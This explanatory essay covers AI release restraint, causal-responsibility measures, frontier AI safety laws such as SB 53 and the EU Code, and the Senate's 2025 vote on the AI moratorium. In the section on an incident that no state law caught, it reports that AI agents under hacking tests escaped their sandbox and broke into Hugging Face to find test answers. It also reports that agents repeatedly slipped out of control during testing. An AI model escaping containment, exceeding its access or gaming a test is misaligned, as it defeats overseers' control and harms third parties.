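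Other developers have taken similar positions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that some safeguards are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

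OpenAI's third condition is essentially the but-for test, so it can miss harm that another cause would also have produced. Suppose three companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth arrives that blocks only 20%. Attackers can already use the fourth, so each of the others could argue that dropping to 50% would add little risk. If all three did so, they would still be more protective than the fourth, but attackers would have three other weak services to choose from if the fourth fixed its safeguards or went out of business. A developer using such a clause should therefore also ask what would happen if the rival's system disappeared, and promise to restore its old safeguards in that case.

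GPT-5.5 would not obviously have triggered these clauses, because OpenAI released it with safeguards. The clauses are more relevant to a rival that publishes a comparable model for anyone to download.

### Parfit on acts that make no difference

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to judge an act only by the difference it makes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. The but-for test implies that neither shooter harmed the victim, which Parfit considered absurd. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own.

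To stop this principle from blaming bystanders, Parfit limited the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If three developers release dangerous models and any one release would have been enough to cause the harm, the group contains all three but not a fourth developer that released nothing. Halpern's definition of an actual cause gives a similar result. The three releases together are the cause, and each is part of it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because the other two releases would have to be withheld before the harm depended on it.

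Parfit applied the same idea to harms made up of tiny contributions. In one case, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, the button presses leave the victims in agony. The ten developers who each add 2 units of risk are in much the same position if nobody can detect an increase of that size.

The usual objection is that judging the group's conduct doesn't settle what any one member should do. In 1997 the philosopher Frank Jackson similarly argued that a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does. A developer controls only its own release. If the other two will go ahead regardless, the harm is the same whatever it does. Calling its release wrong would then mean asking for a sacrifice that helps nobody and may deprive its users of something useful.

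Parfit accepted that what you should do can depend on whether someone else would take your place, so he did not think people should always join the group that achieves the most. In another of his cases, four people are needed to rescue 100 miners. You can join three others, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If you go elsewhere, somebody else will take your place at the mine. Your share of the mine rescue would be 25 lives, but Parfit thought it was clear that you should save the ten, because then 110 people live instead of 100.

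Donald Regan gives the best reply to the objection in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). He proposes that people should first find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan open to that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If the other two developers would hold back if the first did, releasing is wrong because it prevents a plan that would have worked. If they will release whatever the first does, then under Regan's rule, this harm does not make the first developer's release wrong.

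On this account, the group verdict means a developer should check whether its rivals' plans are fixed before assuming they are. Developer A may predict that B and C will release anyway, while B and C each predict the same about the other two. All three predictions can be correct, partly because each developer acts on its own.

### The chance of being pivotal

An act is *pivotal* if changing it alone would change the outcome. Suppose harm of 100 follows if any of three developers releases. If the first developer releases, the harm is certain. If it holds back, it prevents the harm only if both rivals also hold back. With n rivals, each of which independently holds back with probability p, the expected harm averted is

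100 × pⁿ

If both rivals are certain to release, p = 0 and restraint averts nothing. If each holds back with probability 0.2, restraint averts 100 × 0.2² = 4. If the first developer's restraint raises that probability to 0.5, it averts 100 × 0.5² = 25. The developer would have averted 4 of that 25 without influencing its rivals, and the other 21 come from its influence.

| Chance that each rival holds back | Harm averted, 2 rivals | Harm averted, 5 rivals |
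|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 33 |

If releasing the model would do 10 units of good, holding back is worthwhile when its benefit is 25 units but not when it is 4. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether holding back influences rivals.

Holding back a model is less likely to make a difference when there are more rivals, because any one of them could release a similar model. Even if each of five rivals is 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is only about a third. This calculation assumes that they decide independently. Suppose instead that two rivals always make the same choice, perhaps because they face the same law or read the same test results. If each is 20% likely to hold back, the chance that both do is 20% instead of 4%, so restraint averts five times as much expected harm.

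### Did restraint influence rivals?

The evidence is best for GPT-2. By August 2019, OpenAI could point to several groups that had limited their own releases. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release the large version of GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially withheld the large versions of their model, Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as the GPT-2 and Grover models already available.

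According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Connor Leahy announced a replication of GPT-2 and planned to release it in defiance of OpenAI. Leahy then publicly decided against it, arguing that the field needed shared habits of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. In an *Addendum* on the model's quality, Leahy conceded that it was weaker than OpenAI's but still declined to release it, partly because a release would undermine the message about caution.

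This is good evidence that OpenAI influenced people, but the Brown students released their model anyway. When a single release is enough to make such a model public, persuading most rivals to hold back only delays that outcome. Not everyone who copied the method thought the danger justified the publicity. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

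OpenAI also hoped to influence later, more dangerous decisions. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release, though others had disputed it. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the company first gave people access.

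Three of the seven people credited with OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Anthropic's decision in 2026 seems to follow OpenAI's example, but the two decisions may be alike because these people kept their views. That would make the resemblance weaker evidence that restraint spreads to rivals.

It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic influenced OpenAI. Both companies now give verified defenders fuller access than the public gets. But OpenAI says it introduced safeguards specific to cybersecurity with GPT-5.2 the previous December, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so both companies may have been responding to the same danger. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 to the public just over two weeks after Anthropic held Mythos back.

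### Did it buy time for defenders?

A delay can be valuable even if rivals are certain to catch up, as long as defenders use it. In an update to *Project Glasswing* on 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

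Progress was slower on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count probably left out some patches.

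Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 projects in Anthropic's public record. That record leaves out many of the flaws the model found, because people have to review each one before Anthropic reports it.

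These totals don't measure what the delay achieved. Defenders would have found some of the same flaws with models that were already public. Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Attackers might never have found some of the others. The head start prevented harm only where it let defenders fix a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have exploited before it was fixed. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such flaws there were.

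The benefit came from giving defenders access as well as from keeping others out. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos from everyone and told nobody, defenders would have gained nothing from the delay. OpenAI achieved less in the nine months it held back the full GPT-2 model. It built a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

### What to write down before deciding

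After a developer holds back and no disaster follows, it is easy to claim that restraint worked, and just as easy to claim that it was pointless. A developer can make its decision easier to judge by recording its predictions beforehand. For Mythos, some of the evidence for checking them now exists:

| Prediction to record | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|
| When each rival will release a comparable model, and with what safeguards | OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with blocks on risky requests, after 16 days |
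| How each rival's plans will change if the developer holds back | Rivals' plans and statements from before and after the announcement |
| How many serious flaws defenders will fix by a given date | Maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported open-source flaws by 22 May |
| How many of those flaws defenders would have found with public models | Results from running a public model on the same code |

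The second prediction matters most in the worked example, and it is the hardest to check. A developer should name the rivals it hopes to influence and explain why they would respond, for instance because they have promised to match its safeguards. It should also estimate the probability that each rival will act as hoped, both if the developer holds back its model and if it releases it. If the two probabilities are the same, the developer doesn't expect to influence that rival.

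The record should include the downsides of holding back, such as defenders left without access, and the conditions for ending the restriction. It should also separate the developer's choices from outside constraints. For example, US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 for a time, and whatever that interruption prevented should not count as an effect of Anthropic's restraint.

In May 2019, OpenAI listed the factors behind its second release of GPT-2, including how likely others were to replicate the model, how soon they might do it, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. But it gave no probabilities or dates, so nobody can now check whether the Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 did so earlier or later than OpenAI expected.

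## Overlapping rules for frontier AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their first safety policies, usually called *safety frameworks*, before any law required them. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Since 2025, laws in Europe and the United States have started to require frameworks from developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. A developer that publishes one now may be keeping an earlier promise, obeying one of several laws, or doing what it would have done anyway, so repealing any one of the rules might not change what it does.

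### Four sets of rules

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The number of signatories later grew to 20. The companies agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The UK government said they would publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

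The EU's AI Act has placed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), providers can show that they comply by signing the Code, which independent experts drafted. Providers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act is similar and will take effect in January unless Congress overrides state AI laws first.

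| Rules | Agreed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force August 2024, Code published July 2025 | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | December 2025, final version March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

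*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS, shows how much these rules overlap. Asterisks in the comparison mark requirements found in only one of the four sets of rules.

| Duty | Seoul | EU Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Promised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours*, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
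| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Get an outside assessment | No | Yes*, with exceptions | Only disclose whether they used one | Only disclose whether they used one |

The Code makes exceptions for models that resemble one already judged safe and for providers that cannot find a qualified assessor. Illinois has since approved a law, SB 315, that also requires outside assessment.

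SB 53 shares each of these duties with at least one of the other rules, so its separate effect is hard to identify. But from 1 January to 2 August 2026, it was the only one of the four that a regulator could enforce, so changes in those seven months are the best evidence of its effect. It is also the only one that protects whistleblowers under American law.

### Comparing covered and uncovered firms

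If a firm's framework improves after a law takes effect, the firm may have been improving it anyway. The standard remedy, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, is to subtract the change among firms that the law does not cover:

effect = change in covered firms − change in uncovered firms

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria shortly before SB 53 took effect. Suppose someone repeats the exercise and finds that covered firms meet 30 criteria, up from 20, while uncovered firms meet 16, up from 10. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two gains, 10 − 6 = 4 criteria.

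This assumes that the covered firms would also have improved by 6 without SB 53. SB 53 covers firms because they are large, and large firms have more safety staff and attract more criticism, so they might have improved faster even without the law.

Firms can also comply early. SB 53 became law more than three months before it took effect. If covered firms met 3 of the 20 criteria counted in the first measurement only because they expected the law, their starting point without it was 17, and the effect is 7 criteria instead of 4. An evaluator could take the first measurement earlier, before anyone expected the bill to pass, but then other events have more time to affect the result. Uncovered firms may also copy the covered ones, which again makes the law's effect look smaller than it is.

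It isn't clear which firms SB 53 covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the computing threshold, all from OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic had no model on that list but had already published a framework written for SB 53.

Evaluators could also compare firms that signed the EU Code with firms that refused, but very few refused. Meta declined, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Suppose an evaluator ranks eight large developers and finds that Meta, the only one that did not sign that chapter, improved least. Even if signing had no effect, Meta would have a one-in-eight chance of coming last, so the result would be weak evidence. The AI Act also binds Meta whether it signs or not, so the comparison could reveal only the effect of signing.

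The staggered start dates may be more useful. If the RAISE Act has an effect of its own, developers that now take up to 15 days to report an incident should start reporting within 72 hours in January 2027. General progress in safety would not explain a sudden change in reporting times on that date.

### What researchers have measured

Voluntary promises had a mixed record before these laws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government starting in 2023. It credited 12 with advancing safety research but only five with reporting their safety evaluations. Early signatories tended to do better. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments had still not published a framework by November 2025.

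A legal duty could make the most difference for those eight, but three of them are Chinese companies that may be too small for SB 53 to cover. The other twelve signatories had already published frameworks, so SB 53 cannot have been necessary for them to publish unless they were anticipating it.

The most detailed study of changes to the frameworks is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and classed each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved elsewhere or new. Zhu then checked whether the developer's account of the revision identified each change. AI models did much of the classifying, and no second person did it independently.

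Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers that published an account of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, though they mentioned about half of these in general terms. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% compared with 52%).

Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect:

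| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes not clearly identified | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% | 72% |

Zhu makes no causal claim from these figures, which compare different sets of firms. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear on both sides of the first row. Anthropic's share of unidentified changes rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined share barely changed, from 61% to 63%. SB 53 also requires only a justification when a developer changes its framework, which the developer can give without listing every change.

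Two other revisions are hard to explain by the laws alone. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code, added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, more than any other developer in the study. It may have been catching up with its rivals, and a count of commitments doesn't show how much each one matters. xAI made 44 substantial changes between December 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no published account of them. If SB 53 covers xAI, the company was required to publish a justification, though Zhu does not accuse it of breaking the law.

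The clearest sign of SB 53's influence is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet the law's requirements, separately from its voluntary policy. In it, Anthropic promises to justify any important change within 30 days, in almost the same words as SB 53, so it is difficult to believe that Anthropic would have written the framework without the law. But Zhu found that Anthropic had moved some of the framework's contents, such as commitments about security audits, from the voluntary policy. For those commitments, the law may have changed Anthropic's paperwork and legal exposure more than its conduct.

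This evidence is mostly about what companies publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

### An incident that no state law caught

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, although it seemed a likely case for the law's reporting rule to make a difference.

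Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

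Arnold and Llerena think the first two conditions were arguably met but doubt that the third was. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents in exactly the same way, so their laws would not have required a report either, and New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference. The three laws resemble safeguards that all miss the same dangerous requests.

The EU Code looks broader, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and requires providers to report them within five days. But Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The EU could not yet enforce its rules on model providers in July, so a similar incident now would be a better test of them.

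OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, so SB 53 made no difference to whether the public heard about it. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Whether SB 53 helped may therefore depend on what one thinks California would have had instead. It compares better with no law than with SB 1047, which would also have required annual outside audits. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

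One state's law can also influence another's, which further complicates the comparison. New York's legislature passed its original RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. New York then amended the act to match California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Without SB 53, New York might have kept the higher penalties, so the amended RAISE Act does not show what backup New York would have provided if California had done nothing.

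### Has anyone enforced these laws?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and that the attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. SB 53 was meant to deal with much the same conduct, but the complaint's caption instead cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public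 nuisance, so the state evidently did not need a special AI law to bring the case.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the investigation has produced more information about such incidents than SB 53's reporting rule was designed to collect.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked providers of the most advanced models additional questions about their safety duties. These requests rely on the AI Act, but they are an early step and do not mean that anyone has broken it. The RAISE Act has not taken effect, so nobody can enforce it yet.

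### Redundant, or harder to abandon?

People on both sides of the debate over SB 53 have accepted that it asks large developers for little that is new. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes the law's text, which says that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law for *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies the law covers "are basically already doing these things". According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

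Politics made this overlap likely. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It also found that many of the same companies, academics and campaigners helped shape both the American and European rules. Similar rules and similar conduct may therefore have common causes, so a close match between a law and firms' conduct is not evidence that the law changed anything.

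The best counterargument is that firms can abandon voluntary promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development under certain conditions. A law that repeats what firms already do can still be useful as a backup if some of them would later have stopped. The firms may also have written their frameworks partly because they expected regulation. If so, their good conduct before 2026 is weaker evidence that the laws were unnecessary.

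But SB 53 does little to stop developers from weakening their promises. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", and then be honest about the plan and follow it. A developer may still change the plan, and Zhu's figures suggest that most changes to existing commitments loosen them. The law could also encourage vaguer promises, because a developer can now be fined for breaking a precise one.

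SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and far less for the largest developers. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and restrict access to its models, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European rules would probably do more than SB 53 to stop a large developer that wanted to abandon its framework.

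So far, SB 53 seems to have changed some documents and given critics a legal standard to cite, but there is little evidence that it has made any large developer's models safer. Its value as a backup is untested. There would be good evidence of that value if developers not covered by the law stopped publishing frameworks while similar covered developers continued, or if internal records showed that a company wanted to drop its framework but kept it on legal advice.

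## The Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws

A budget bill backed by President Trump contained a provision, usually called the *moratorium*, that would have penalised states for regulating AI. The US Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, about three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the kind of law the provision would have discouraged. State governors, conservative activists, consumer groups and AI safety groups had all campaigned against the moratorium, and some claimed credit for the vote. But the Senate would still have removed the provision if a dozen senators had switched their votes.

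### How the provision failed

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a pause on state AI regulation in May 2024. House Republicans wrote a ten-year version into the budget bill, which passed the House by one vote in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, said she would have voted no if she had known the moratorium was in the bill. Switching her vote could have defeated the bill, although House leaders might have dropped the moratorium to keep her support.

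Senate Republicans used *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Its rules restrict provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition of receiving a share of $500 million in new funding. States that accepted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. If they broke the terms, they would also have risked their share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

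Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The governors wrote to Senate leaders to defend states' rights. The attorneys general warned that the moratorium would nullify laws against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes and discriminatory rent-setting algorithms.

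On Sunday 29 June, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate, agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. But Axios (2025) reported that critics soon objected to a new clause requiring states to prove that these laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

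Most people following the bill thought the compromise had settled the matter. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, described how it came apart:

| Time | Event | Votes to remove the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 29 June | Blackburn and Cruz agree on the five-year version | 49 expected |
| Monday morning | The activist Mike Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon attack the deal on Bannon's show | 49 expected |
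| Monday, 8 p.m. | Blackburn withdraws from the deal | 50 expected |
| Monday, after 9 p.m. | Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, backs Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium | 51 expected |
| Tuesday, about 4 a.m. | The Senate votes | 99 actual |

The expected figures assume that all 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed the moratorium, along with the Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, who had already said they did. The amendment to remove the moratorium needed 51 votes, or 50 plus Vice President JD Vance's. Even Cruz voted against his own plan. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

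### One forty-ninth each

Under the but-for test, no single senator's vote made a difference. If Blackburn had switched sides, the vote would have been 98–2 and the Senate would still have removed the moratorium. The same is true of the other 98 senators in the majority, and a switch by Tillis would only have made the vote 100–0. Yet the moratorium would have survived if all 99 had voted to keep it.

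Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed measuring the degree of responsibility in such cases as 1/(k + 1). In an election, k is the number of other votes that must change before a voter becomes pivotal, meaning that switching that voter's vote would reverse the result. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already pivotal, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch, making the vote 6–5, before any remaining supporter becomes pivotal, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6. Voters on the losing side score 0.

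Blackburn's amendment needed 51 votes and got 99, so k = 99 − 51 = 48. Each of the 99 senators who voted for it therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/49, or about 2%, and Tillis has none. These figures measure how far each vote was from being decisive. They are not shares of the credit, which would add up to 1, because they add up to about 2 here and would have added up to 51 in a 51–49 vote.

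Later that day, as the legal blog Inside Privacy reported, the Senate passed the whole budget bill 51–50, with Vance breaking the tie, so every vote for the bill was pivotal. A Republican who voted for both the amendment and the bill has a degree of responsibility of 1/49 for the amendment passing and 1 for the bill passing.

Chockler and Halpern used an early version of Halpern's definition of an actual cause, under which each of the 99 votes is a cause by itself. Under the modified definition, no single vote is a cause, but any group of 49 of those votes is, because if all 49 had switched, only 50 would have remained.

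Neither version accounts for what the senators knew. To include this, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

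The same calculation works for credit, and it gives Collins more than the senators who joined at the end. Suppose when Collins backed the amendment, she thought it equally likely to pass by 51–49 or 99–1. Her expected degree of responsibility was ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/49, or about 0.51. A senator who was sure by 4 a.m. that 98 others would vote the same way gets 1/49, or about 0.02.

### How people judge voters

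In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum tested whether people's judgements follow this measure. They recruited 208 people in the United States, each of whom considered 17 votes by committees of three or five members. The researchers created 170 situations by varying how many votes a policy needed, which party supported it, which party each member belonged to and how each member voted. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a member was for the result, and they rated only members who had voted for the winning side.

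Ratings rose the closer a member came to being pivotal, as the formula predicts. They also rose when a vote was unexpected, either because most other members had voted the other way or because the member had gone against the party. In the best-fitting statistical model, raising a member's degree of responsibility from 1/5 to 1 added about 12 points. Disagreeing with all four colleagues, instead of agreeing with them all, added about 22 points, and going against the party added less than 4.

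Participants didn't think overdetermination removed most of the responsibility. If all five members of a committee vote for a policy that their party supports and that needs only one vote, the fitted model gives each member about 45 points, while the formula alone gives 20.

On this evidence, people would probably give Blackburn and Collins more credit than the Democrats, whose votes nobody doubted. But they could also credit Cruz, because his vote against his own plan was the most surprising, even though it had no effect on the result. The committee members in the experiment voted simultaneously, so none of them could join the winning side after seeing that it had won.

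### Votes that depended on other votes

Many Republicans seem to have voted against the moratorium only because it was already lost, so the 99–1 result probably overstates how many senators opposed it. Nguyen reported that these Republicans had expected Trump to endorse the moratorium at about 1 a.m., which would have given them political cover to vote for it, and that they gave up when no statement came. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, said Republican leaders had arranged the lopsided vote to reunite their side before the vote on the whole bill.

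Allowing for this changes the result of the but-for test. Suppose that 51 senators made up their own minds and the other 48 joined only after seeing that all 51 had committed. If Blackburn had kept her deal with Cruz, only 50 would have committed, the 48 would not have joined, and the amendment would have failed 50–50. Blackburn therefore passes the but-for test, as do Collins and the other 49 in the first group, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 instead of 1/49.

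None of the 48 late joiners passes the test. Yet the formula raises their degree of responsibility to 1/2, because if Blackburn had dropped out, any one of them who voted for the amendment anyway would have supplied the 51st vote. Using the formula can therefore mean assigning people responsibility for a stand they would never have taken.

This model assumes that nobody would have replaced Blackburn. Before the vote, Obsolete reported that two other Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, also had concerns about the moratorium. Without Blackburn, the amendment to remove it would still have had 51 votes if Collins and one of these two had supported the amendment. But Blackburn was the moratorium's leading critic, so her acceptance of the compromise gave doubtful Republicans a reason to support the moratorium. If she had stood by the deal, some of these potential replacements probably would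 have too.

The 48 late votes may have helped make the result last, even though they didn't affect whether the amendment passed. Opponents of the moratorium told Obsolete they feared that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, would restore it in a final amendment full of the majority's priorities. Such amendments often pass on party lines. He could have done that more easily after a 51–49 vote than after a 99–1 vote.

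Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, argue that people also judge responsibility by how important someone seemed before anybody acted, which they call *criticality*. Gerstenberg and colleagues later calculated it as

1 − P(success without the person's contribution)/P(success with it)

Suppose on Sunday opponents had a 70% chance of removing the moratorium with Blackburn's help and a 20% chance without it. Her criticality would then be 1 − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71. A senator who would have followed the majority has a criticality of 0. So anyone who wants credit for the result needs to show how they influenced Blackburn or one of the few others whose decision was still open.

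### Testing a claim about a single event

Nobody can rerun the vote, and there are too few similar votes for a statistical comparison. Historians and political scientists often handle such cases by *process tracing*. They break a causal claim into steps, work out what evidence each step should have left, and then look for it. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the main tests:

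- In a *hoop test*, the evidence should exist if the claim is true. A claim that fails is probably false, but one that passes may still be wrong.
- In a *smoking-gun test*, the evidence would be very surprising unless the claim were true. Finding it nearly proves the claim, but failing to find it does little damage.

Probabilities show why the two tests work in opposite directions. The odds of a claim after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by

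P(evidence if the claim is true)/P(evidence if the claim is false)

Here is what happens to a claim that starts with a probability of 50%:

| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of the evidence if the claim is false | 50% | 2% |
| Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | 66% | 94% |
| Probability of the claim if it doesn't | 9% | 42% |

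### Who changed Blackburn's mind?

Davis and Bannon make the most detailed claim. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators, or about 90 per senator if spread evenly. Bannon said he had promised Blackburn his audience's support on Monday morning and told her she did not have to compromise.

This claim requires that one of the two reached Blackburn before she withdrew, and it passes that hoop test. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she had abandoned the deal, two hours before she confirmed it and while a Republican aide was still telling reporters the opposite. Bannon could hardly have known this without a good source, and he said Blackburn had told him herself. That is close to smoking-gun evidence that they talked, but she could have decided before he called. Her spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her, though a senator might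 want to deny that even if it were true.

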